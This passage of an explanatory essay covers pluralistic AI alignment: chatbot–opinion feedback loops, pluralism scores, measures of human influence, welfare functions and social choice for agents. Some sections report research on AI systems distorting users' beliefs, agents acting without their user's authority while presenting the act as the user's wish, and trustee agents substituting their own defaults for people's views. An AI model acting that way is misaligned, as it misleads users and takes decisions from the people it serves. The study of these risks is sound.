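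A computer simulation then combined sorting and feedback. It had 5,000 users on a left–right scale and four models that started close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, users tended to choose models near their own position, and each model moved 5 percent of the way towards the average feedback of its users, while a small correction pulled it back towards the centre. Small accidental differences between the models grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the divergence largely disappeared.

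The correction limits how far a model can follow its users. Under the simulation's equations, a model with an unchanging audience ends up five-sixths of the way from the centre to that audience's average position. When the researchers made the correction five times stronger, the figure fell to one half. Settings consistent with the experiments produced growing differences in some cases and shrinking ones in others, so the spiral was not inevitable. The researchers did not test whether users would notice the differences training had created and choose accordingly.

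This is a problem for pluralistic alignment because each model in such a market could pass its own test. If a developer uses its customers as the reference population, a model that drifts towards them will match them better. A single model might instead learn to answer Democrats and Republicans differently, as Mistral's model did on about a fifth of questions in an exploratory test. The two groups would still be separated, but in private conversations with the same model, which could make joint decisions harder.

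### Why no setting solves the problem

A developer could try to prevent drift by anchoring the model to opinion from before the chatbot existed. This limits drift, but it also limits changes in opinion that people make for good reasons. Suppose a report on children in overcrowded flats would raise support for urgent cases from 45 to 60 percent if there were no chatbot. With L = 0.2 and a model frozen at 47 percent, support reaches only 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 47 = 49.6 percent. The report fails to change the result of the vote because residents keep hearing the old balance of opinion from the chatbot.

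Developers might try a compromise by training partly on the current survey and partly on the original one. The table shows the result for L = 0.2 and the same 2-point error.

| Weight on the current survey | Shift caused by the error | How much of the 15-point change gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| Half | 2.7 points | 5 points |
| All | 8 points | 15 points |

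In this model, any setting that lets through more of a real change in opinion also lets through proportionally more of the error, so the ratio between the two is the same in every row. A developer that tracks current opinion also copies the AI's own influence on it, while one that anchors to past opinion holds the public to views it may have left behind.

The developer's choice of data therefore doesn't solve the problem. The drift shrinks relative to real changes in opinion only if the error gets smaller or residents rely less on the model. Both can be hard to observe from inside the feedback loop.

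### What pooling, surveys and comparison groups can fix

Pooling means that models learn from a shared mix of users instead of each from its own audience. Törnberg and colleagues tested it on a very small version of Qwen, replacing increasing shares of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole surveyed population. Divergence on unseen questions fell from 31.9 percent with no pooling to 21.3 percent with a quarter of the feedback pooled, 16.9 percent with half, 10.0 percent with three-quarters and 3.8 percent with all of it. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

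Pooling addresses separation, but it doesn't remove an error that all the models share. Two housing chatbots that learn from the same residents and both overstate support for urgent cases by 2 points will together shift opinion as much as one chatbot would. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families, which makes shared errors plausible. Rival companies also have little reason to share their data. Törnberg and colleagues suggest common reference datasets or independent audits, and point out that even with pooling, somebody has to decide whose preferences define the shared target. A company that simply pooled all its feedback would give most weight to whoever uses its product most.

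People often suggest fresh human surveys as the first remedy, and these do prevent one kind of failure. Hardt considers language models trained partly on human writing and partly on the previous model's output. If a fifth of each new training set comes from people, only 11 percent of the initial error remains after ten rounds. The error shrinks more slowly if developers keep all the old data. If each round adds as much data as the original set held, again one-fifth from people, 66 percent remains after ten rounds.

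But the calculation assumes that the human data are independent of the model, and a survey of residents who have talked to the chatbot is not independent of it. In the housing example, the developer surveyed real people again before every retraining, and opinion still drifted by 8 points.

Surveys help more if the city uses them to find and correct the error. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 randomly chosen respondents, so a survey of 400 would probably miss the error. The city could also use surveys to estimate how much residents rely on the chatbot. Hardt shows that, if nothing else is changing, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from successive retrainings. In the example, opinion moves by 1.6 points in the first round and 1.28 in the second. The ratio is 0.8, so L is 0.2, and the city could predict the full 8-point shift after two rounds. In practice, the city would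 have to distinguish movements that differ by a third of a point. A survey with a margin of a tenth of a point would need nearly a million respondents, and any news story about housing could distort the ratio.

The city could measure the chatbot's influence more directly by choosing a comparison group of residents and having the chatbot explain the allocation rule to them without giving any view on it. The group must be chosen at random, because residents who avoid chatbots by choice may differ from the rest in age, income or politics. If 53 percent of the other residents support urgent cases and 45 percent of the comparison group do, the 8-point difference is an estimate of the chatbot's influence. Detecting a difference that large would usually take about 600 people in each group. Detecting the 1.6-point shift of the first round would take about 15,000 in each, so a city is likely to notice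 the drift only after it has grown.

The comparison also gets worse over time. Unexposed residents talk to exposed ones and read posts that AI has edited. If the chatbot has indirectly moved the comparison group by 3 points, the measured difference is only 5, and the city underestimates the influence. Assigning whole neighbourhoods or towns to each group reduces this contact but leaves fewer units to compare. Once most people use AI for news, search and writing, a truly unexposed group may be impossible to find, so the best time to set one up is before a system becomes widespread. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run such trials because the companies can randomise what users see. For outside researchers, they suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

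A difference between the groups doesn't prove the chatbot has done harm. Residents may have learned from it that urgent families wait in hostels for months, and changed their minds for that reason. The city could test both groups on such facts, and ask those who changed their minds why. If exposed residents know no more than the others but favour urgent cases more often, the chatbot's bias is a more likely explanation than learning. Somebody must then have the authority to make the operator correct the chatbot before the next vote.

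## What a pluralism score says about a society's control

A city that wants an operator to correct a biased chatbot needs evidence, usually a score that compares the chatbot's answers with those of a reference population. Interpreting such scores takes some arithmetic, because two chatbots can have the same score even when only one omits an opinion held by a tenth of residents.

### Distance from a population

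Suppose 70 percent of residents want the housing office to go by waiting time, 20 percent want urgent cases first and 10 percent want a lottery. *Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the gaps between the residents' shares and the chatbot's:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of residents who choose answer y, and Q(y) is the share of the chatbot's answers that favour it. The distance is 0 when these shares are identical and 1 when the residents and the chatbot have no answer in common. A distance of 0.10 means that ten of every hundred chatbot answers would have to change to match the residents' shares.

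*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JS) compares each set of shares with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ × Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / M(y))

Researchers often report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which also runs from 0 to 1.

| Chatbot | Waiting time | Urgent cases | Lottery | TV | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly overstates urgent cases | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
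| Never favours the lottery | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Always gives the most popular answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.41 |

For the chatbot that never favours the lottery, M is 70, 25 and 5 percent. The sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05) = 0.036 for the residents and 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) = 0.079 for the chatbot. The average of the two sums is 0.057, and its square root is 0.24.

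Wu and Bodhwani use the same shares to show that TV can miss an omitted opinion. JS distance reacts more strongly here, but it can also be small when few people hold the omitted view. They therefore want testers to report results for low-frequency answers alongside the overall distance. They also ask researchers to state whether they are reporting the JS distance or the JS divergence, and which base of logarithm they used. The chatbot's score of 0.24 becomes 0.06 if the developer reports the divergence, and 0.20 if the developer reports the distance with natural logarithms.

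An average over many questions can also mislead. A model with an average TV of 0.10 on 200 questions might score 0.02 on 180 of them and 0.82 on the other 20, and those 20 could be the ones people argue about.

Small samples add error even when the model is perfect. If a group splits evenly between two answers and the tester asks only 50 of its members, a model that gives each answer exactly half the time will still have an average TV of about 0.06. The method of questioning also matters. A tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, sample its answers many times, or ask it to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as the same measurement.

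### Fidelity to a requested perspective

A steerable model should move towards the group it is told to represent, so its score compares two distances:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D can be total variation (TV) or another distance. Suppose 70 percent of pensioners favour waiting time over urgent need, and the model splits 50–50 by default, so the TV distance is 0.20. If the model favours waiting time in 65 percent of its answers when told to answer as a pensioner, the distance falls to 0.05, an improvement of 0.15. If it favours waiting time in 95 percent of answers, the distance rises to 0.25 and the improvement is −0.05. In the second case the model responds strongly to the instruction but exaggerates the pensioners' preference, so it represents them less accurately than it did by default.

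The improvement depends on the starting point, so a tester needs both the starting and final distances. A model that starts at 0.02 can't improve much, while one that moves from 0.60 to 0.40 improves a lot but still represents the group badly. Wu and Bodhwani recommend rewording the instruction to see whether the result holds, and including questions on which groups agree. If pensioners and everyone else support lift repairs equally, a model that changes its answer when told to answer as a pensioner shows a difference that doesn't exist.

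Surveys don't provide a target for a value or a school of thought, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that human judges, or a reward model trained for that value, could rate how faithfully the answers reflect it. Whoever instructs the judges or trains the reward model then decides what counts as faithful.

### What alignment training did to the distance

The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training moved most of the tested models away from survey respondents. Those measurements are now dated, but they still show how to read a score. Google's Gemma 7B was at a JS distance of 0.33 from Japanese respondents before training and 0.51 after. American and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart, so the trained model was about twice as far from the Japanese respondents as the Americans were.

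The model had not become more American, either. Its distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and from Germans from 0.35 to 0.51. Sorensen and colleagues found that the aligned models concentrated their answers on fewer options, which can produce a large distance by itself. In the housing table, the chatbot that always gives the most popular answer has the worst score, even though it identifies the majority correctly.

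The size of the effect depended on how developers trained the model. Alpaca and Tulu, two models built on Meta's original LLaMA, were at a distance of 0.45 and 0.54 from Japanese respondents, compared with 0.40 for LLaMA. GPT-3's distance changed by only 0.01.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the view that a model's pluralism score depends on its training target. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment method designed to bring a model's answers closer to a population's. Wu and Bodhwani now list several that train directly on survey answers or group preferences. In an experiment by Törnberg and colleagues, copies of a model moved towards whichever party supplied most of their feedback, which also supports this view. A buyer therefore needs a new measurement of the version on offer, with the population and questions named. Even a good measurement may not reveal the drift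 that occurs when the model has already influenced the people surveyed.

### Whose views the field measures

Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works that were public by mid-October 2026 and placed 29 of them in a grid of objectives against reference populations. The grid has 38 entries because a paper can appear in more than one cell.

| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
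| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Because the Overton cells are empty, no study in the grid offers a test designed to tell a disability organisation whether a chatbot presents the views that disabled people consider reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani propose a test in which several well-sampled groups see the same question, suggest views, and record which they consider relevant or defensible. The empty steerable cell means less, because an instruction such as "answer as a libertarian" often names no population that a survey could sample. One coder classified the papers, and an empty cell means only that the search found no paper that met the criteria.

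A score in one column of the grid can't replace a score in another. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, where the model swaps two groups' preferences, the total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. The Jensen-Shannon distance for each group is 0.53, about the same as the distance between Gemma after training and Japanese respondents.

Wu and Bodhwani code each work in their survey by its objective, reference population, type of contribution and publication status, but not by who holds the power to decide. Some of the works do discuss authority, including the proposal for adaptive pluralistic alignment, which has juries and voting rules, but Wu and Bodhwani place that proposal outside the grid because it concerns how to combine preferences. They separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and suggest that the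 rules for combining views may need public or institutional justification in high-stakes settings. For use outside the laboratory, they recommend measuring whether people can find minority views, whether people feel represented, and how good the resulting decisions are. They say evidence that pluralistic objectives improve real outcomes is still limited.

### When the decisions matter more than the opinions

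An organisation that gives decisions to a language model needs to know whether the model follows the organisation's policy, which a test of opinions can't show. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) measured this by fitting the same statistical model to an organisation's past decisions and to a language model's decisions on the same cases. Each fit gave a list of weights for the facts of a case, such as how much a long loan counts against an applicant. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposed.

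The researchers first used 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. Across ten models, the similarity between the model's weighting of the facts and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models that weighed the facts more like the court also reached its verdict more often (correlation 0.85). When they described the court's weights in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91.

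In their other test, they analysed 600 historical German consumer credit decisions, split evenly between good and bad risks. All five models were about as accurate as a coin toss, at 44 to 54 percent, but their decisions differed widely. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated about 33 applicants as good risks and was 52.5 percent accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini rated about 408 as good risks and was 48.3 percent accurate. An organisation choosing between the two on accuracy would barely notice that DeepSeek-v3.2 turned away nearly everybody.

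This supports checking more than accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that models can make equally good decisions for different reasons. None of the models did the credit task well, and in the court cases, where some did well, process and accuracy went together. The method also captures only the facts the researchers coded and assumes each fact separately adds to or subtracts from the result.

The credit decisions also show why following the organisation more closely isn't always better. The old policy gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When the researchers described it to the models, they gave more weight to loan duration and the applicant's checking account, but four of the five gave less weight to foreign-worker status and none gave it more. Most people would welcome this, but Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models resisted discrimination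 or were simply bad at adopting an unfamiliar policy. If a city's residents voted for a lawful rule, a model that behaved this way could apply only the parts it already tended to apply.

Process similarity concerns decisions, so it comes closer to measuring control than a score based on distance from public opinion does. But it compares a model with whatever policy the organisation has, and doesn't show who wrote that policy or who can change it.

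### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence directly. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Their political indicators include AI's role in making policy and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand the law.

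These proposed measures still need to be developed and have no numerical values yet, and someone must decide how to define the terms in each. Suppose an official signs off 200 of a model's recommendations in an eight-hour day. She has less than two and a half minutes for each, so a record that lists her as the decision-maker may be formally correct but misleading in practice. An auditor could add 20 recommendations with known errors to her queue. If she catches only two, the office should count most of the decisions she signs off as the model's.

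Researchers have made more progress in measuring what happens to individual users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with 3,000 simulated requests. It covers six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries.

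A language model scores each answer by starting at 10 and deducting points. In one example, a statistics student asks for help understanding a problem but doesn't want to be given the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asks guiding questions and suggests an experiment, and scores 10. Claude 3 Haiku explains the answer outright and loses 18 points, so it gets the minimum score of 0.

The models' support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The researchers tested this by giving users unusual priorities, such as a fondness for palindromes, and checking whether the model steered them towards conventional ones such as money. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard or maximising its scores, partly because people disagree about what agency requires. For example, an experienced user may prefer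 a quick guess to a clarifying question.

The benchmark's test of important decisions comes closest to measuring delegation. Users ask the model to make a major choice for them, say that they will act on its answer, and give reasons such as stress. A model that leaves the choice to the user protects her authority over her own life, but this gives her no more authority over a government office that uses the same model.

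*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) is a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at that low rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have several thousand such cases daily.

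The study measures potential because researchers who see a single conversation usually can't see what the user does next. They did find some people who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a developer who relied on approval ratings could mistake a loss of agency for an improvement.

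One of the paper's hypothetical examples connects individual and collective influence. A person who values a forest asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates her position. If the same thing happened to thousands of residents, the council would receive many comments but get a false picture of residents' views. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

### A better score with fewer human decisions

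A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year. It uses one language model to answer residents' questions about benefit policy and to decide some of the claims. In a survey on how the office should treat late paperwork, 60 percent of residents would allow more time, 30 percent would reduce the payment and 10 percent would refuse the claim.

In the first year, the model favours these options in 20, 40 and 40 percent of its answers, a TV of 0.40. Its developer retrains it on the survey, and by the third year the shares are 50, 35 and 15 percent, a TV of 0.10. Over the same period, the office raises the model's share of claim decisions from 5 to 80 percent. Managers have told the model to refuse every late claim, although officials allow more time for 60 percent of the late claims they handle. Suppose 1,000 claims are late each year and the model decides the same share of late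 claims as of other claims.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from public opinion (TV) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Claims decided by the model | 5% | 80% |
| Late claimants who get more time | 570 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 |
| Officials needed, at 500 claims each | 19 | 4 |

The office can truthfully announce that the model's distance from public opinion has fallen by three-quarters. Yet most residents would allow claimants more time, and 450 fewer claimants a year now get it. The retraining changed the model's answers when residents ask for its opinion, but the managers' instruction determined how it handled their claims.

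The rise from 5 to 80 percent doesn't prove that residents have lost control, though. Suppose the elected council had ordered the office to give all late claimants more time, and officials were following the order in only 60 percent of cases. If the managers put the council's rule into the model's instructions, 800 claimants would get more time from the model and 120 from officials. The council would then have more influence over late claims, as long as it could still change the rule and check that the office applied it. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that extends human abilities and AI that displaces human influence as an open research question, and the share of decisions made by AI isn't enough to tell the two apart.

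### What a joint measure would need

It is better to publish representation and human involvement separately than to combine them into one index, because whoever chooses the weights can decide whether the index rises or falls. At the benefits office, representation, measured as 1 minus the TV distance, rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Involvement, measured as the share of claims that people decide, falls from 0.95 to 0.20. With equal weights, the index falls from 0.78 to 0.55. If representation counts for 75 percent, the index rises from 0.69 to 0.73. The index rises whenever representation counts for more than about 71 percent.

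The measurements should also cover the same decisions. For late claims, the office could report what residents want, what the adopted rule requires, and what claimants received. It should report results separately for claimants and the general public, since most residents may never apply.

Responsiveness would show whether people can still steer the system. When an authorised body changes a rule, an auditor can measure responsiveness by dividing the actual change in decisions by the change the new rule requires. Suppose the council in the original case votes to give all late claimants more time, so the number who get it should rise from 120 to 1,000 a year. If the yearly rate over the next six months is 560, responsiveness is 440/880, or 50 percent. The auditor should record the delay and find out whether the model or the officials caused the shortfall, which requires access to decision logs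 that the operator can't edit.

A city can also test responsiveness in advance by running a copy of the system on past claims under a different rule. This can show that the software is able to follow a new instruction, but not that managers would issue one they disliked, so the measure also has to include the legal power to compel them and how often they have complied.

Finally, the measure should include what it would take to return decisions to human officials. At 500 claims per official, the office would need 16 more officials to decide every claim itself. If recruiting and training them takes a year, the council will depend on the model for a year after voting to withdraw it. An office could shorten that delay by having human officials keep deciding enough claims to stay practised and train others, even when the model is cheaper.

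## Agents that act for many people at once

After the benefits office's experience, a city might demand that both the model's answers and its decisions reflect the public. This is harder for decisions, because an answer can set out three views of late paperwork, but the office has to choose whether to give the claimant more time, reduce the payment or refuse the claim.

Sorensen and colleagues think their three definitions also apply to actions. They suggest steerable agents for people who want to customise a tool, and distributional models for predicting what others, such as drivers on a road, may do. Predicting what drivers will do is a different task from driving, though. They add that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Because agents also use software tools and hand work to other components, Ratto and colleagues think pluralism has to cover how a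 system resolves conflicts and when it calls in a person.

### The three forms when a model acts

An Overton agent can list the reasonable options before it acts, but it still has to choose one. Ratto and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The earliest specialist appointment is six weeks away, and she can't afford more time off work. A chatbot could list the case for medical caution, for protecting her income and for saving urgent appointments for others. The scheduling assistant they propose applies a rule instead. It puts clinical risk first when the evidence points to harm, chooses between medically acceptable routes based on the patient's burdens, and offers only what the clinic's resources allow. It would probably tell her to ask for a reassessment. If the rule put the clinic's resources first, she might have to wait the six weeks.

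When people's stated preferences don't settle what to do, an agent should notice this and ask. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish these cases from ones that preferences do settle. An agent built on such a model may act without its user's authority and present the action as what the user wanted. A tool that combines many people's preferences may report a consensus that doesn't exist in its data. Testers can give an agent cases that its instructions leave open and count how often it asks.

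A steerable agent needs a rule for whose instruction takes priority. Suppose the housing director tells the allocation agent to hold ten flats back for repairs, the council's rule requires it to fill every flat, and an applicant asks for the one on the ground floor. If the agent obeys the latest message, whoever writes last decides. If it always obeys the director, she can override the council's rule whenever she disagrees with it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that current agent systems have no built-in way to tell users' roles apart, keep one user's information from another or resolve conflicts between users. The city therefore has to write down the order of authority itself.

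A distributional agent, which follows each view as often as residents hold it, chooses its actions by lottery. Suppose 60 percent of residents want to keep an old market hall and 40 percent want to demolish it for flats. The agent then has a 40 percent chance of demolishing the hall. On average, 52 percent of residents get what they want (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), compared with 60 percent if the agent follows the majority. Demolition also can't be undone, so the question can come up again only if the hall survives. If the agent draws again every year, the hall has about an 8 percent chance of standing after five years (0.6⁵), even if opinion never changes.

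Suppose ten district housing offices each run a copy of an agent, and 60 percent of residents want to serve households by waiting time while 40 percent want urgent cases first. If each copy picks its rule at random, weighted by those shares, there is a 25 percent chance that exactly six offices go by waiting time and a 17 percent chance that most offices adopt the minority's rule. Two identical households that apply at different offices have a 48 percent chance of facing different rules. A single draw for all ten offices would treat those households alike, but would have a 40 percent chance of imposing the minority's rule on the whole city.

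The city can avoid the lottery if it can divide what it is handing out. For example, it could allocate 60 of 100 flats by waiting time and 40 by urgent need, and everyone would know the shares in advance. It can't divide a decision about whether to demolish a market hall in this way.

### How a welfare function picks the winner

Where an agent must choose one action for everybody, it needs a rule for combining what people want. One kind is a *welfare function*, which turns several people's utilities (numbers for how good an option is for each of them) into one score. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions, in which u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of n people:

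w(α) = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the rule uses the geometric mean there (the nth root of the product of the n utilities). As α grows towards infinity, the score approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

Suppose an agent manages a building for three tenants and has money for one project. Option A is a roof garden. Two tenants would love it, but the work would put the lift out of service for a year, and the third tenant uses a wheelchair. The tenants' utilities for option A, out of 10, are 9, 9 and 1. Option B is new windows, which have a utility of 5 for each tenant.

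| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.33 | 5 | A |
| α = 0.5 | 5.44 | 5 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.33 | 5 | B |
| Worst-off person (α = ∞) | 1 | 5 | B |

The choice switches at an α of about 0.71. Sorensen and colleagues also mention a rule that counts the people whose utility is above a threshold, and it is just as sensitive to its setting. With a threshold of 4, option A satisfies two tenants and option B satisfies all three. With a threshold of 6, A still satisfies two and B none. The tenants' utilities are the same in every case, so whoever sets the rule decides the outcome. A landlord who sets α to 0.5 has in effect chosen the roof garden, though few tenants would guess that from the number.

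The scores are also comparable only if one person's 5 means the same as another's. If the third tenant rates options out of 100 and reports 10 and 50, the average favours the windows by 20 to 9.33, only because her numbers are bigger. The geometric mean favours the windows on either scale, since multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten multiplies both options' scores by the same factor. Sorensen and colleagues list comparability among the limits of the approach, along with the risks that an average gives fanatics too much influence and that majority rules let most people tyrannise the rest.

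### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

A city could avoid comparing utilities by asking residents only to rank the options. Combining these rankings is a problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use this theory deliberately, because a system trained on conflicting feedback combines preferences even if no one chose how.

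The most famous result in social choice theory is Arrow's theorem, about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options. Arrow required such a rule to accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, and put one option above another whenever everybody does. He also required the group's order of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meet all these conditions.

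The theorem doesn't show that no fair way of deciding exists, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting meets every condition. It also doesn't rule out welfare functions, which use more information than rankings contain but assume that utilities are comparable. For rankings, Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule without dictators or vetoes has to relax the last condition and let preferences about other options matter. Many rules do that, and they can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ballots, shown here with the options renamed for the housing office.

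| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Waiting time | Urgent cases | Lottery |
| 4 | Waiting time | Lottery | Urgent cases |
| 9 | Urgent cases | Lottery | Waiting time |
| 4 | Lottery | Waiting time | Urgent cases |
| 2 | Lottery | Urgent cases | Waiting time |

The *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second. The lottery wins with 25 points, urgent cases get 24 and waiting time gets 20. *Instant runoff* removes the lottery, which has the fewest first places, and passes its ballots to those voters' next choices, so waiting time wins by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. The lottery beats waiting time by 15 to 8, urgent cases beat the lottery by 13 to 10, and waiting time beats urgent cases by 12 to 11, so the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, waiting time's win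 over urgent cases, so urgent cases win.

An agent built on a language model may already contain one of these rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that the standard reward model used in RLHF, given unlimited data and free to score each answer separately, ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. The model therefore favours options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others reject. In the example, the Borda count chooses the lottery although only six of 23 voters put it first. Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to a majority verdict, which produces a different rule that counts how many of these pairwise votes an answer wins.

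Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer waiting time to urgent need, and the agent adds a third plan that is almost a copy of the urgent-need plan, which everybody ranks just below the original. The 60 give waiting time 120 points. The urgent-need plan gets 60 points from them and 80 from the other 40 residents, so it wins with 140 even though no resident changed her mind. This matters more for agents than for elections, because an agent often drafts the options itself and language models tend to produce many versions of the same idea. An auditor can test for the problem by adding a reworded copy of the losing plan and checking whether the decision changes.

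### Why people report differently once reports count

A resident has little to gain by lying in a survey that only shapes a chatbot's answers, but she may gain a lot once an agent acts on what she says. In the building, the third tenant can rate the windows at 10 instead of 5, which raises the windows' average to 6.67, above the roof garden's 6.33. The other two can respond by rating the windows at 0. If all three exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the roof garden averages 6.67 and the windows 3.33. The averages then reflect only how many tenants prefer each option, although the rule was meant to weigh how much they care.

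The geometric mean and the worst-off rule are no safer, because a single tenant can reduce an option's score to 0 by rating it 0. This gives every tenant something close to a veto, which the least honest tenants will use first.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to every rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance. Unless one person dictates the result, there will be some situation in which a voter does better by misreporting her preferences. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common or that people will recognise them. To benefit from misreporting, a voter usually needs a good idea of how others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters without this information may have less motive to misreport, but that nobody can guarantee they will lack it. A pluralistic model that accurately predicts what residents think could supply it,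 and an agent that votes for its user could then work out on every ballot whether a lie would help.

The theorem doesn't apply to some decisions, such as those where each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. In that case, nobody gains by misreporting if the result is the median. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people whose true ratings are 6, 6 and 3. The average is 5, and the third person can lower it to 4 by reporting 0, but the median is 6 either way. A city could use the median to decide how many of its 100 flats to reserve for urgent cases, but not to choose between a park, a clinic and flats, because those options don't lie along a scale.

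Choosing at random also removes the incentive to misreport preferences, which gives the distributional agent an advantage. It acts as if it had drawn one resident at random and followed her first choice, so a resident can only hurt herself by naming something other than her true first choice. The drawback is that a lottery decides what happens to the market hall.

### Experiments with agents that vote and bargain

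Researchers have begun to test agents that stand in for people, though mostly with simulated people or past decisions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent should vote on someone's behalf. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as her constituents would, from a trustee, who votes for what she judges to be in their interests. The MIT researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 varied Americans. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on proposals on each simulated person's behalf, both as delegates and as trustees.

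As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, and a formula weighed the near future against the distant one. In one version, the model scored each vote from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods, and the formula multiplied the scores for each later period by a further factor of α. Someone has to set this α too, though it is unrelated to the one in the welfare functions. If a yes scores 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 and a no scores 50 throughout, the agent votes yes at α = 1, by 330 to 300, but no at α = 0.5, by 98 to 77.

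On 15 contested topics, models that voted for people as trustees with a long view moved towards their default vote, the one they gave without a biography. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57 percent of people when it acted as a delegate and 72 percent when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63 and 83 percent. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Votes for Republican and low-income profiles shifted most, so the people whose views differed most from the model's also lost the most representation.

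The trustees did better on five topics where experts largely agree. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. But the models' defaults matched the experts' views on all five, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned well about people's interests or drifted towards their defaults on both sets of topics. The voters were also invented, so none of them could say whether a trustee had understood their interests.

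According to the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), Capponi and colleagues ran another experiment in which groups of AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight large decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens. The agents agreed strongly with the actual outcomes. This agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of proposals passed. If 90 percent had passed, an agent that always voted yes would have been right 90 percent of the time. Where votes are weighted by tokens, agreeing with the outcome can also mean agreeing with the largest holders. Matching the result of a vote is also much easier than voting correctly for each member.

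An agent that negotiates for someone also has to deal with the other side. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built a test of 75 conversations in which an agent represents one party, its principal, and talks separately to another, such as a vendor, who presses it for information or concessions. A good agent resists this pressure but still meets its principal's reasonable requests. For example, a housing agent negotiating repairs must not tell the contractor the city's maximum price, but must disclose it when the council asks.

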